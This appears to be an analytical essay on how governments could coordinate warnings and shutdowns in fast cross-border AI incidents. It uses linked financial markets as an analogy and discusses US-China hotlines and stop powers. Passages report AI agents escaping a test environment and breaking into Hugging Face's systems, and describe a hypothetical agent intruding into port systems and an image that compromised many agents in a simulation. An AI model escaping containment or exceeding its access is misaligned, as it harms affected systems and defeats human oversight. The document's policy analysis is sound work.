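# International coordination on fast-moving AI incidents: what linked market failures teach

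## How linked systems fail together, and what counts as a cross-border AI incident

International coordination on AI incidents is the work governments do together when an AI system causes, or nearly causes, harm in more than one country. They warn each other, stop the system and deal with the damage. A company can train a model in one country, run it from data centres in a second and sell it in a hundred more, but an official who can order it switched off can usually do so in only one country. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that the cross-border mechanisms already in working order were not designed for AI, while those designed for AI were voluntary and lacked detail.

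Governments and researchers have proposed direct alert lines between governments, shared rules for stopping AI systems, and a standing arrangement for responding together. Others would put national defences first. There is little record of how any of these approaches work for AI, but there is one for financial markets. Exchanges whose prices move together have halted trading under different rules, most famously in the October 1987 crash, and regulators have sometimes learned of trouble abroad too late to act.

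### Incidents, near misses and speed

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm, or would have caused it but for luck or quick action. An incident is a near miss if it causes little or no harm but exposes a fault that could recur.

Not everyone counts near misses as incidents. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reserves the word for events that lead to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard, and counts near misses as hazards. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this definition with others and finds that they differ on near misses. The AI Incident Database, a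 public collection of reports, accepts "near harm" events. The EU's AI Act covers only harm that has happened. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful models, mostly requires death, injury or catastrophe, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York has adopted California's definition.

The wider meaning is more useful for coordination between governments. If someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the developer can see the theft but not what the thief does with the weights abroad, so a rule that requires confirmed harm will probably apply too late, as Gomez and colleagues argue. They also cite a near miss from January 2026, when researchers at the security firm Wiz got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents (programs that carry out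 tasks on their own), in under three minutes. The researchers found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, and could control agent accounts that had financial permissions.

The wide definition brings in more reports, which can overwhelm the people who have to read them. It also mixes cases where a safeguard worked with cases where the defences failed and only luck prevented harm.

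*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) defines an incident as cross-border if its impacts, scale or causal chain extend beyond one state. This broad test includes many slow incidents. A *fast* cross-border incident also spreads faster than authorities in different countries normally exchange information, and no single country can contain it. Two cyberattacks that did not involve AI show how widely the time available for detection can vary. In the SolarWinds campaign, attackers went unnoticed for about fourteen months while tainted software updates reached some 18,000 organisations, so better detection could have ended the campaign sooner. The NotPetya malware went off almost everywhere at once, which left no time for detection, and did more than $10 billion of damage.

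Legal deadlines give a rough idea of how quickly authorities normally learn of an incident. Under the AI Act, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and fifteen days otherwise. California allows fifteen days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies send these reports to their own regulator, and any message to another country comes after that. Compared with these deadlines, an incident that does most of its damage within a day is fast.

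Divided oversight, as well as speed, can make an incident hard for governments to contain. Gomez and colleagues point out that each regulator may see only part of the event, and that the authority that does see it may have no jurisdiction to act.

### How arbitrage ties two markets

Markets have had the same trouble for decades, and the mechanism there is well understood. It takes a few terms to follow.

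An index, such as the S&P 500, is a number that tracks the combined price of many shares. Investors can't buy an index directly, so exchanges and fund companies sell products that follow it. In an index futures contract (a future, for short), two parties agree on a price now and commit to settling, on a fixed later date, the difference between that price and the index's level on that date. An exchange-traded fund, or ETF, typically holds the shares themselves, and its own units trade on a stock exchange all day. Moser explains in *Circuit breakers* (Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, 1990) that large investors like index futures because one quote prices the whole basket, whereas the index has to be added up from hundreds of separate share prices.

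Arbitrage means buying in one market and selling in another when their prices drift apart. For an index future the fair price is roughly

F = S × (1 + (r − d) × T)

where S is the index level, r the yearly interest rate, d the yearly dividend yield and T the time to settlement in years. To take invented figures, with the index at 100, interest at 4 percent, dividends at 2 percent and three months to run, the future should cost 100.5. Now a large seller pushes it down to 99. A trader buys the future at 99, borrows the shares and sells them at 100. At settlement the two positions cancel, whatever the index has done in the meantime, and the trader keeps about 1.5 before costs. Many firms run programs that look for exactly this. Their buying lifts the future and their selling lowers the shares, until the gap is too small to pay for the trades.

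So selling that starts in futures spreads to shares, often within seconds, and the traders who spread it don't need an opinion about what the companies are worth. Traders also connect an ETF with the shares it holds, and they connect markets across borders. For example, futures on Japan's Nikkei 225 index trade in Osaka, Singapore and Chicago. Markets connected in this way are linked markets, and they stay linked only while traders can deal on both sides.

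A trading halt is a temporary stop to trading in one security, one market or all markets. A circuit breaker is a halt that a preset price move triggers automatically. Kodres reports in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that under the US rules in force in 2020, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 stopped share trading for 15 minutes, a 13 percent fall stopped it for another 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall ended trading for the day. A price limit lets trading continue, but only within a set price range. If buyers will only pay less than the floor, the effect is much the same as a halt.

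Even one company's rulebook can treat linked products differently. At the 20 percent limit, according to CME Group's *U.S.-Based Equity Index Futures Price Limits*, index futures may go on trading at or above the floor while the options halt. (CME runs the Chicago exchange where these futures trade. Older writers, Moser included, use "circuit breaker" for all these devices.)

### A worked example

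Every number in this example is invented, and it ignores interest and dividends.

1. Bad news takes a share index from 107.5 to 100, a fall of about 7 percent. The stock exchange's circuit breaker stops trading in shares. The futures exchange, in another city and under another regulator, has no such rule, and its future also stands at 100.
2. A pension fund wants to cut its risk and cannot sell shares. It sells futures instead, which protects it almost as well. Other funds do the same.
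3. Arbitrage traders would normally buy futures as they got cheap, but they cannot sell shares against them, so they stay away. The remaining buyers want a discount for carrying the risk. The future falls to 90.
4. Screens everywhere now show shares at 100 and futures at 90. With both markets open, let us say, both would have settled at 96. Four of the ten points are then news about the companies, and the other six come from the missing buyers. Nobody watching can tell them apart, and many people read all ten as news.
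5. When shares reopen, holders who would have sat still at 96 have seen 90, and they sell.

The need for cash makes this worse. If a trader bought futures and sold shares at 100 just before the stock exchange halted, and the futures then fell to 90, the trader owes ten points on the futures that day but cannot collect the matching gain on the shares until the stock exchange reopens. According to Moser, when halts do not coincide, traders cannot use gains in one market to cover losses in the other, so they borrow or sell whatever still trades.

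A less alarming reading of the same ten points is that 90 may have been the right price, and futures reached it while the stock exchange was shut. In that case the halt only delayed the fall. Kodres, reviewing the research, reports that trading halts are harmful in most models for this sort of reason, because they keep prices from reflecting what people know, but that circuit breakers do better in models where some traders know more than others.

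In Moser's account of 13 October 1989, the roles were reversed, and futures trading stopped while shares kept trading. At 1:43 pm Chicago time, negotiators announced that financing for a buyout of UAL, the parent of United Airlines, had failed. After the exchange halted trading in UAL's shares, sellers turned to the nearest substitutes, such as other airlines, and trading in several of those stopped too. At 2:07 the S&P 500 future hit its limit, 12 points down, and trading in it stopped until 2:30. New York share volume between 2:00 and 2:30 was 45.9 million, compared with an average of about 12.6 million per half-hour earlier in the day. The future reopened, fell to 30 points down within fifteen minutes, and stopped trading again. Share volume in the last half-hour was nearly five times the average.

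Moser attributes the surge to futures sellers moving to the market that was still open. The news must also explain part of it, and we can't know what would have happened that afternoon without the limit. But about $330 million of orders to sell futures were still unfilled at the close, which makes Moser's explanation hard to dismiss.

### From markets to AI systems

AI systems are linked through shared models, shared cloud providers and agents that act on other firms' systems. Many companies build products on the same few models, so a fault in one model appears at once in every product built on it. Many of these products also run in the same providers' data centres. Agents log in to other companies' systems to place orders, change files and send messages, so trouble at one firm can spread to another.

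Gomez and colleagues distinguish common exposure from contagion, a difference that matters for stopping an incident. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows machines worldwide. This was common exposure because every machine had taken the same update and none infected another. For contagion, Gomez and colleagues cite a simulation in which one doctored image compromised up to a million AI agents as each agent passed it to its neighbours. Withdrawing the original image would not have fixed the agents that already had it.

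The counterpart of a trading halt is a national suspension order, in which a regulator or court makes a company stop offering an AI system in that country. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists steps that providers may need to take in a security incident. A provider could use several of them to carry out a suspension order: revoking customers' access, isolating the servers that answer requests, returning to an earlier safe version, and restricting what agents may do.

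Suppose country A suspends a model while country B leaves it running. To finish their work, some of A's companies route their requests through an office in B, and others switch to a rival product, which may use the same faulty model. An attacker who has lost access in A tries B. Officials in B see the suspension and have to guess whether A knows something they don't or is merely being careful. This resembles the ten-point gap, except that there is no price to measure it.

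This analogy fits some cases better than others. Investors who cannot sell shares have a strong reason to sell something else within minutes. Attackers and stranded customers have a similar reason to move elsewhere, but no such motive drives a plain malfunction across borders. Later sections test the analogy against the market episodes and the AI incidents of 2026.

Market failures are worth studying because they are much better documented than AI incidents. Linked markets have broken down many times, exchanges record trades to the second or finer, and official inquiries have examined the records. Six commissions studied the 1987 crash alone. AI incidents have no comparable record yet. The OECD's incident monitor relies on news articles and takes one to four days to process an event, and most entries in the AI Incident Database arrive weeks or months late. Gomez and colleagues report that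 nobody can name the developer in more than a third of recent incidents.

### Warning, stopping and responding

The proposals for coordination address three tasks, which are easy to run together and which call for quite different powers.

Warning means telling the authorities in other exposed countries that an incident has begun. In the worked example, the stock exchange would call the futures exchange as it halted trading. Warning requires an alert channel, which is a named and staffed line between governments. The channel gives the caller no power over anyone.

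Stopping means taking the system out of use. The proposal here is a shutdown protocol, an agreed rule that sets which AI systems stop, what triggers the stop, who orders it, and how the systems restart. In the example, both exchanges would halt at 100 and reopen together.

Responding covers the remaining work, such as sending experts to a country that has too few, restoring services and keeping the public informed. A response arrangement sets out in advance who does each task. The nearest equivalent in markets is a central bank that makes sure traders can borrow when they owe cash on one side and cannot collect on the other.

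Gomez and colleagues make a similar division. In their framework, a spreading incident calls for other countries' help to contain it, to warn those exposed, or to make up for a government's lack of capacity. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* also treats detection, escalation and containment as separate problems. It finds no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, should trigger an emergency response.

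Each task needs an escalation threshold, the condition at which an incident must go to a higher or international level, but the thresholds need not be the same. A false alarm by phone wastes an hour of someone's time, while a mistaken shutdown could take away software that a hospital is using. A government might therefore sensibly phone its neighbours on a suspicion but want strong evidence before it shuts anything down.

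## The case for a direct alert channel between governments

An alert channel is the least demanding remedy for governments. Each side pays for a duty desk and promises to call when something goes badly wrong. Neither has to slow its companies down, admit inspectors or switch anything off. In return, each gets time to prepare for incidents that began abroad and a better chance of telling an accident from an attack.

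An alert channel requires so little of governments that even people who want to win the AI race can support it. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, proposed an alert line to China in September 2026. Earlier that month, he had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race, as Gonzalez reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026).

### When a malfunction looks like an attack

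The argument that carries most weight with security officials is that a government could mistake an AI accident for an attack. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent at an American logistics company malfunctions one night and starts breaking into the port systems where it normally books berths, including several in China. Defenders there see skilled intrusions from American servers at many ports at once, much as they would in a deliberate attack. If officials in Beijing conclude that it is an attack, they may retaliate. The Americans, who may not know about the agent yet, then see what looks like an unprovoked attack.

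Blaise Metreweli, head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, said in a speech that war, rapid technological change and declining trust were making miscalculation more likely (EconoTimes, *MI6 Chief Links Conflict, Distrust and AI to Rising Escalation Risks*, 2026).

A call from Washington could stop the misunderstanding early, but only if Beijing believes it. A government that had launched an attack would also call it an accident, so the call has to be one an attacker would be unlikely to make. Warning Beijing before its defenders notice anything gives up surprise, which an attacker usually wants to keep. Washington can also give facts that Beijing can check, such as the network addresses the agent is working from and the minute at which the company will cut it off. If the intrusions stop at that minute, the claim of an accident becomes much more credible.

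Some invented numbers make the effect clearer. Say officials in Beijing start out thinking accident and attack equally likely. They expect an innocent government to send an early, checkable warning 80 percent of the time, and an attacker to fake one 10 percent of the time. Once such a warning arrives, the chance that they are looking at an accident is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

If no warning arrives, the same calculation gives 18 percent, because an innocent government would normally have called. This second figure should worry supporters of a channel. Once a line exists, silence suggests guilt, yet a government may be silent only because the company at fault has not told it anything. If each government expects calls that the other is too disorganised to make, the line could leave both worse informed than they were without it.

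### The US-China channel so far

Reuters reported on 21 July 2026 that Washington and Beijing were planning an official dialogue on AI. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious, saying that the Trump administration wanted the talks because it feared that China was pulling ahead. They also expected the administration to tighten its controls on Chinese AI further.

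Bessent proposed an alert line during talks in New York with China's vice premier, He Lifeng. On 20 September Bessent told reporters that the United States had suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as ABC News reported in *Bessent* (2026). He compared AI to any other cross-border activity and said more transparency between the two leading AI powers was very important. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought the mechanism would set a precedent that other countries might follow.

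Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to continue their AI dialogue, prevent misuse together and keep AI under human control. He said they should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other". As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the leaders had not reached a formal AI agreement.

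By 26 September, both governments had published lists of results that included the channel. The American list is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the lines quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange by November, and had agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The seventh of eight items in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, closely matches the American text but uses "AI" wherever the White House uses "SI".

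The difference is probably just vocabulary. Trump wants "SI" in all US documents because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Yonhap reported that the leaders had agreed to use the new term, but Beijing's list does not use it. Someone will still have to settle, before the first call, whether an "SI incident" includes an old, cheap model doing a lot of damage.

Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to Newsroom America's summary of the text that the Treasury released, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he said that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and to set up a direct channel so that either could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. The plan included no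 commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, said that the two countries would gain from cooperation and lose from confrontation, according to Sedensky's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026).

In September Bessent had spoken of any AI incident that could affect national security. The November version uses the phrase "its models", which most naturally means that each government is responsible for the models its own companies make. The difference may matter if, for example, a firm in Ohio downloads a Chinese model, modifies it and loses control of it. The Chinese developer may never hear about the incident, and the American government may not consider the model American.

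Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks, but it does not mention the channel. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which covers an interview Bessent gave the day after the meeting, does not mention it either. Bessent named the agreement on human involvement in military decisions as a major achievement of the trip. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a warm mood but continuing disputes over AI chips and export controls. The presidents are due to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

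There is no public sign that the channel is working. These statements don't report a first call or even a test, name the office that answers on either side, or explain what counts as serious. The channel may be working anyway, since governments have good reasons to keep such details private. But nearly seven weeks after the summit, Bessent was still describing it as something the two sides expected to set up. Beijing has confirmed the agreement under its own name, which Xinhua did not do on 20 September, but has not said how it would use the channel.

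Deciding who staffs the channel is hard, because the finance minister and the vice premier for trade who negotiated the idea don't run the sort of office that tracks intrusions at night. The two militaries have a separate track. They agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and their working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), the group discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. If a commercial AI agent gets into a navy's supply system, officials who don't already know which line to use may lose an hour finding out.

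### What Singapore and Britain propose

A line between Washington and Beijing leaves out every other country. If an American model starts damaging hospitals in Singapore, the US-China agreement does not oblige anyone to tell Singapore.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed on 28 October that interested countries try out a voluntary system for reporting serious AI failures and near misses to one another. He was speaking at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Finland and Norway. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) describes the plan, drawing on remarks that Wong's office published. Participants would first agree on incident categories and the details to record. They would then look for secure ways to collect and exchange reports, test the process, and only then decide whether a broader arrangement could work.

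The reports would come from governments, businesses and others who use AI, because most current information about the safety of the leading models comes from the companies that build them. This could help fill a gap in the US-China plan, since a developer may not know that its model has failed inside someone else's product, but a hospital using that product will.

Wong's model is aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. Wong argued that lessons from serious AI incidents should not stay within one country or company, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The pilot would also cover events that no existing law requires anyone to report. That matters for near misses, which the EU's AI Act leaves out, as the previous section showed.

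The system described here is for learning from incidents, and it would not necessarily warn anyone in time. An airline safety report can still be useful if it arrives a month late, but a warning about an uncontrolled AI agent in port systems would not be. Still, shared definitions and reporting fields would help with both. If countries have already agreed on what to call an incident and which facts to record, a duty officer can fill in an urgent message much faster.

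The pilot is more modest than Wong's 12 October proposal for an independent global body that could audit AI systems, reported in *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies* (Zaidi, 2026). The retreat looks deliberate, since Wong's government has been looking for areas where countries with different rules can still agree. In September one of its ministers, Tan Kiat How, included incident reporting and communication among them, according to *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026). Still, nobody has formally taken up the pilot. Finland and Norway promised talks among experts from interested countries but gave no timetable, and their joint statement did not say that the pilot would go ahead.

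Britain's proposal came from an intelligence chief, which is less usual. In Doha on 5 December, Metreweli, the head of MI6, asked for hotlines with China. According to Lin's *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (2026), Metreweli said, "We need not agree on everything, but we can agree on crisis hotlines," and named incident reporting, testing and human control as other areas for agreement. Metreweli announced no agreement with Beijing, according to Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6's chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026).

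The speech also gives a good reason to include China. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alibaba said in August that people had downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months. "Released models cannot be recalled," Metreweli said. If researchers find something dangerous in a model that a company runs on its own servers, the company can withdraw it, but each person or firm with a copy of an open-weight model has to decide to stop using it, and they can't do that until somebody tells them about the danger. So for these models, a warning may be the main help one government can offer another.

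If every pair of countries in a group of n has its own hotline, the group needs n(n − 1)/2 hotlines, or 190 for twenty countries. A shared system of the kind Wong has in mind would need only twenty connections, but it would let all twenty governments read each message, and some warnings are too sensitive to share that widely.

### What a usable channel has to specify

The public accounts of these proposals say little about the machinery, but much of it follows from what the line is for.

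Washington and Beijing are twelve or thirteen hours apart, so when officials in one capital are at work, most of those in the other are asleep. Each side needs a desk staffed at all hours, a deputy in case the first person doesn't answer, and interpreters who know the technical terms. The desk must also be able to reach the companies, because an officer who receives a warning at three in the morning and has no number for the cloud provider can do little until morning.

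**A fixed form for the first message.** People write badly under pressure, and translation makes it worse. A short form with the same fields every time helps both. At a minimum it would cover:

- which AI system is involved, if the sender knows
- what it is doing, and since when
- which countries or networks it may reach
- how sure the sender is, and whether anyone has stopped it
- what the receiver can do now
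- when the next message will come

In many incidents nobody can name the developer, so the sender will often have to leave the first field blank. Requiring a complete answer would delay the warning.

Governments using an alert channel need to verify who is calling. A forged warning could make a government disconnect its own ports, and a forged reassurance could keep it from responding to a real attack. AI can now imitate a familiar voice, so recognising the caller's voice is not enough. The two sides can exchange cryptographic keys in person beforehand and sign every message with them, then confirm by calling back on a number they already hold. The channel should also avoid networks that an incident is likely to hit, such as the foreign ministry's email, which an intruder may be able to read.

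The receiver should confirm within minutes that a person has read the message. This confirmation should be separate from the considered reply, which can take hours, because otherwise the receiver would be tempted to stay silent until the full reply was ready. If no confirmation comes in time, the sender moves on to the next contact.

The call itself is unlikely to be the slow part, however. Suppose a company takes 6 hours to notice that its agent has gone wrong and another 24 to report it, which is California's limit for the most dangerous cases. Officials spend 4 hours clearing a message. The other government confirms receipt in 15 minutes and needs 2 more hours to reach its own ports and hospitals. The warning takes more than 36 hours in total, only 15 minutes of it on the international line. These figures are invented, apart from California's limit, but they suggest where governments could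 save time. A government could let its duty officer send a first notice marked "suspected" without clearance and correct it later. It could also make companies report sooner, which a hotline agreement would not do.

An alert channel needs rules on who may see each message and how the receiver may use it. A receiver that must keep the whole message secret cannot warn a hospital at risk, but the sender will hold back information if the receiver may publish everything. Cybersecurity teams mark each message with how widely it may be shared, from named readers only to anyone at all, and governments could mark each part of an alert the same way. The sender will also want a promise that the receiver won't use the contents to mount attacks, justify sanctions or embarrass the sender in public. No court will enforce such a promise between Washington and Beijing, so the penalty for breaking it is that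 the alerts stop, which matters only if both sides have found them useful.

That is one reason to use the line before an emergency. Kelly and colleagues argue in the full title of their article that the two governments need "a habit of talking". Weekly test messages and an occasional drill would show whether the phone numbers still work and whether the night shift can read the form, but not whether a leader will authorise an honest call in an emergency. The record of earlier hotlines is better evidence of that.

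### Does a warning help the rival?

An honest warning reveals to a rival which model failed, which safeguard did not hold, what is exposed now and how long the sender took to notice. If the vulnerability is still open, the rival's hackers can exploit it. Bessent's own remarks are part of the case against his channel. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, he said that the American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. Officials who believe that will be reluctant to tell Beijing about American failures. The Chinese commentators who saw the dialogue itself as a trick would presumably be no more willing to report Chinese failures.

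Supporters reply that rivals can share an interest in avoiding an accidental conflict. Bessent said in November that the two countries' interests would not always coincide, and Metreweli acknowledged the challenge that China poses to British security while asking for the hotlines. This is a fair answer to the objection that a hotline requires trust, but it doesn't help officials decide what to put in the message.

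Wong comes closer to a practical answer, proposing that participation be voluntary and that any exchange respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities. The sender of an alert could describe what the receiver is about to see without explaining how the fault works. A message such as "Block these addresses tonight" reveals very little about how a company trains its models. But the sender can't leave out too much, because checkable details make a warning believable, and some of those details are sensitive.

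How much this matters depends on how far the incident has spread. Once the agent is inside Chinese ports, Chinese defenders can see much of what it does, and Washington loses little by explaining the rest. Sharing is riskier when nobody has exploited the flaw yet. If an American model found a way into software that runs power grids in both countries, warning Beijing before the repair was ready could give it a route into the American grid. None of the supporters' replies deals with that case. Rival governments will probably use a direct channel for accidents that have already crossed the border and keep quiet about near misses at home. That would be enough for the hypothetical agent in the ports. Governments may be more likely to report near misses in the smaller groups of willing countries that Wong has suggested, where members have less to fear from one another.

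## The case for shared rules on stopping AI systems

A warning alone doesn't stop an AI system. Even if the alert channel worked perfectly in the case of the booking agent that was breaking into Chinese ports, with US officials calling early and Chinese officials believing them, the agent would still be running on a server in the United States. Port staff could block some addresses and watch for damage, but the people able to turn the agent off work for an American company that has no obligation to the Chinese government. If they doubted the report or didn't answer the phone, the intrusions would continue.

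People who want shared rules for stopping AI systems start from cases like this, and add that stopping a system in one country often just moves the problem elsewhere. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The company blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day, and Italian searches for VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped. This did little harm because the dispute was about privacy. But attackers can also use VPNs, or move to a country that has not acted. In January 2026, for example, only some countries blocked xAI's chatbot Grok.

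Governments also have a reason to wait for others to act first. Suppose attackers are using one popular model against ten countries, and each country that suspends it closes one of the attackers' routes. Suppose also, in invented units, that a suspension costs the country that orders it 3 in lost business and spares each of the ten countries 1 in damage. A country acting alone loses 3 to avoid 1 in damage, so it waits. If all ten act, each loses 3 and avoids 10. An agreement made in advance could get all ten to act, and it would be much harder to negotiate during the attack.

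### Four levels of stop

A stop can be as small as closing one account or as large as shutting down a data centre. The times in this table are rough estimates, counted from the decision to stop rather than the start of the incident.

| What stops | Who can order it today | Time to take effect | What dependent services lose | Effect on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user or agent | The provider, or the firm running the agent | Minutes | Whatever that account was doing | None, unless a hosting company can cut off the machine |
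| One model | Its provider; some regulators, in their own market | Minutes to hours for the provider; days to weeks for most regulators | Every product built on the model, until customers switch | Ends official downloads and hosting; saved copies still work |
| One capability, at all providers | Nobody worldwide; each provider for itself | Days at least, with no agreed procedure | That function, with no rival to switch to | Very little |
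| A data centre's training or operation | The AI company or the owner; perhaps a government in an emergency | Hours | Almost nothing at first if only training stops; everything hosted there if operation stops | Stops copies in that building only |

Providers routinely close accounts, and closing one would be enough to stop the agent in the ports. But if the fault lies in the model itself, every other customer still has the faulty model. Suspending the model cuts off all of them at once. If the previous version doesn't have the fault, the provider can limit the disruption by restoring that version.

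Suspending a capability everywhere makes sense when several companies' models can do the same dangerous thing. Suppose attackers are using whichever model will help them find security flaws in hospital software. Every provider could refuse such requests for a few days while hospitals install fixes. But the hospitals' own security staff may be relying on the same models to find the flaws first, and would lose that help. The providers would also have to agree on what to refuse. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the readiness of measurable capability thresholds as "medium", meaning that putting them into practice would still take significant effort.

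In a data centre, a company can halt training, the process that produces a model, without hurting customers that day. It saves progress at intervals, so it can resume the run later. Halting operation is much more drastic because it cuts off everyone whose requests go to that building, including people using unrelated software.

OpenAI has voluntarily paused some of its training. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the models it was about to deploy. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. In July, during an internal test, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other tests had suggested that its next model might have "critical" hacking ability. The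 company also moved resources into safety work (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

Despite the new safeguards, agents got out of a secure test environment again in September and OpenAI paused training a second time, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). A spokesperson said training would resume only when the company was confident in its additional safeguards, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

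So a leading company can pause its biggest training runs and stay in business. But OpenAI chose what triggered the pause, how long it lasted and the conditions for restarting, and customers kept their existing services. Nobody has tried a comparable stop on models that millions of people were using.

### Who has the legal power

Governments' powers to order a stop are patchy, and the European Union has the clearest ones. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities can make a company withdraw a particular AI product that presents a risk, but they have to evaluate the product first and may then give the company up to fifteen working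 days to act. That timetable is sensible for a biased hiring tool but far too slow for an attack in progress. An authority can set a shorter deadline, so the speed of a withdrawal would depend mostly on how long the evaluation takes.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators order a provider to suspend a service. If a foreign service breaks the rules, regulators can have Chinese networks block it.

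The United States has the leading AI companies but no federal law written for stopping an AI system. California's SB 53 requires reports and carries fines, but gives no official the power to switch off a model. If somebody brings a case, a judge can order a company to stop doing something, sometimes within a day. An old communications law lets the president close facilities for "wire communication" in a war or under threat of one, but it is unclear whether a data centre full of AI chips would count. In practice, I expect someone in the White House would phone the company and the company would agree to stop the system.

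 Other governments can't plan around a favour of that kind.

No government can suspend a capability at every provider in the world, though the Commission could send each provider a separate request. The country where a data centre is located ultimately decides whether it runs. Most of the largest data centres are in the United States and China, so a shutdown protocol that left out either country would miss many of the most important systems.

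### What the proposals would stop

Four proposals get most of the attention, and only part of one deals with emergencies. The rest would control how fast companies develop AI over months or years.

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California cover emergencies in a short appendix to their paper. The main text lists 35 measures governments could use for a planned, coordinated halt, from tracking chip shipments to banning some kinds of research. They judge that 15 face no technical hurdle, 12 need significant work and 8 lack even a working prototype. Data-centre controls, such as switches that turn chips off, are in the first group. Controls built into the chips themselves and controls on home computers are among the least ready.

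The paper separates limits on training from limits on inference (running a finished model). In an incident, somebody is usually running the model already, so limits on training come too late. According to the appendix, shutting down AI systems would be fairly straightforward if they were confined to data centres, but may not be feasible once they run on large numbers of personal computers. Good options seem to be few, since the last resorts it suggests for further research include cutting off parts of the electrical grid.

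A more practical idea in the appendix is to put circuit breakers on the things an AI failure could damage, such as stock markets, power grids and supply chains. A port could close its booking system to all automated customers for an hour without knowing whose model was causing the trouble. This would also work against open-weight models, and the port wouldn't need permission from anyone abroad.

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", dated 28 July 2026, concerns a slower form of control. In it, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Their main concern is AI that automates AI research. They want an international effort but aren't asking anyone to slow down now.

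*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a set level of capability appear in a given country or worldwide. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. The think tank IFP wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. That work could also help in an emergency, because a government that has stopped a data centre will want to prove it to the other side.

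In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he wants the government to be able to block a model's training, use inside the company, or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), these decisions would go through a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret judgments.

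Amodei would also make companies wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. He suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14 days, as Parekh notes in *AI* (2026). Both ideas concern slower control, and a process careful enough to be fair would probably take too long to stop an attack already under way.

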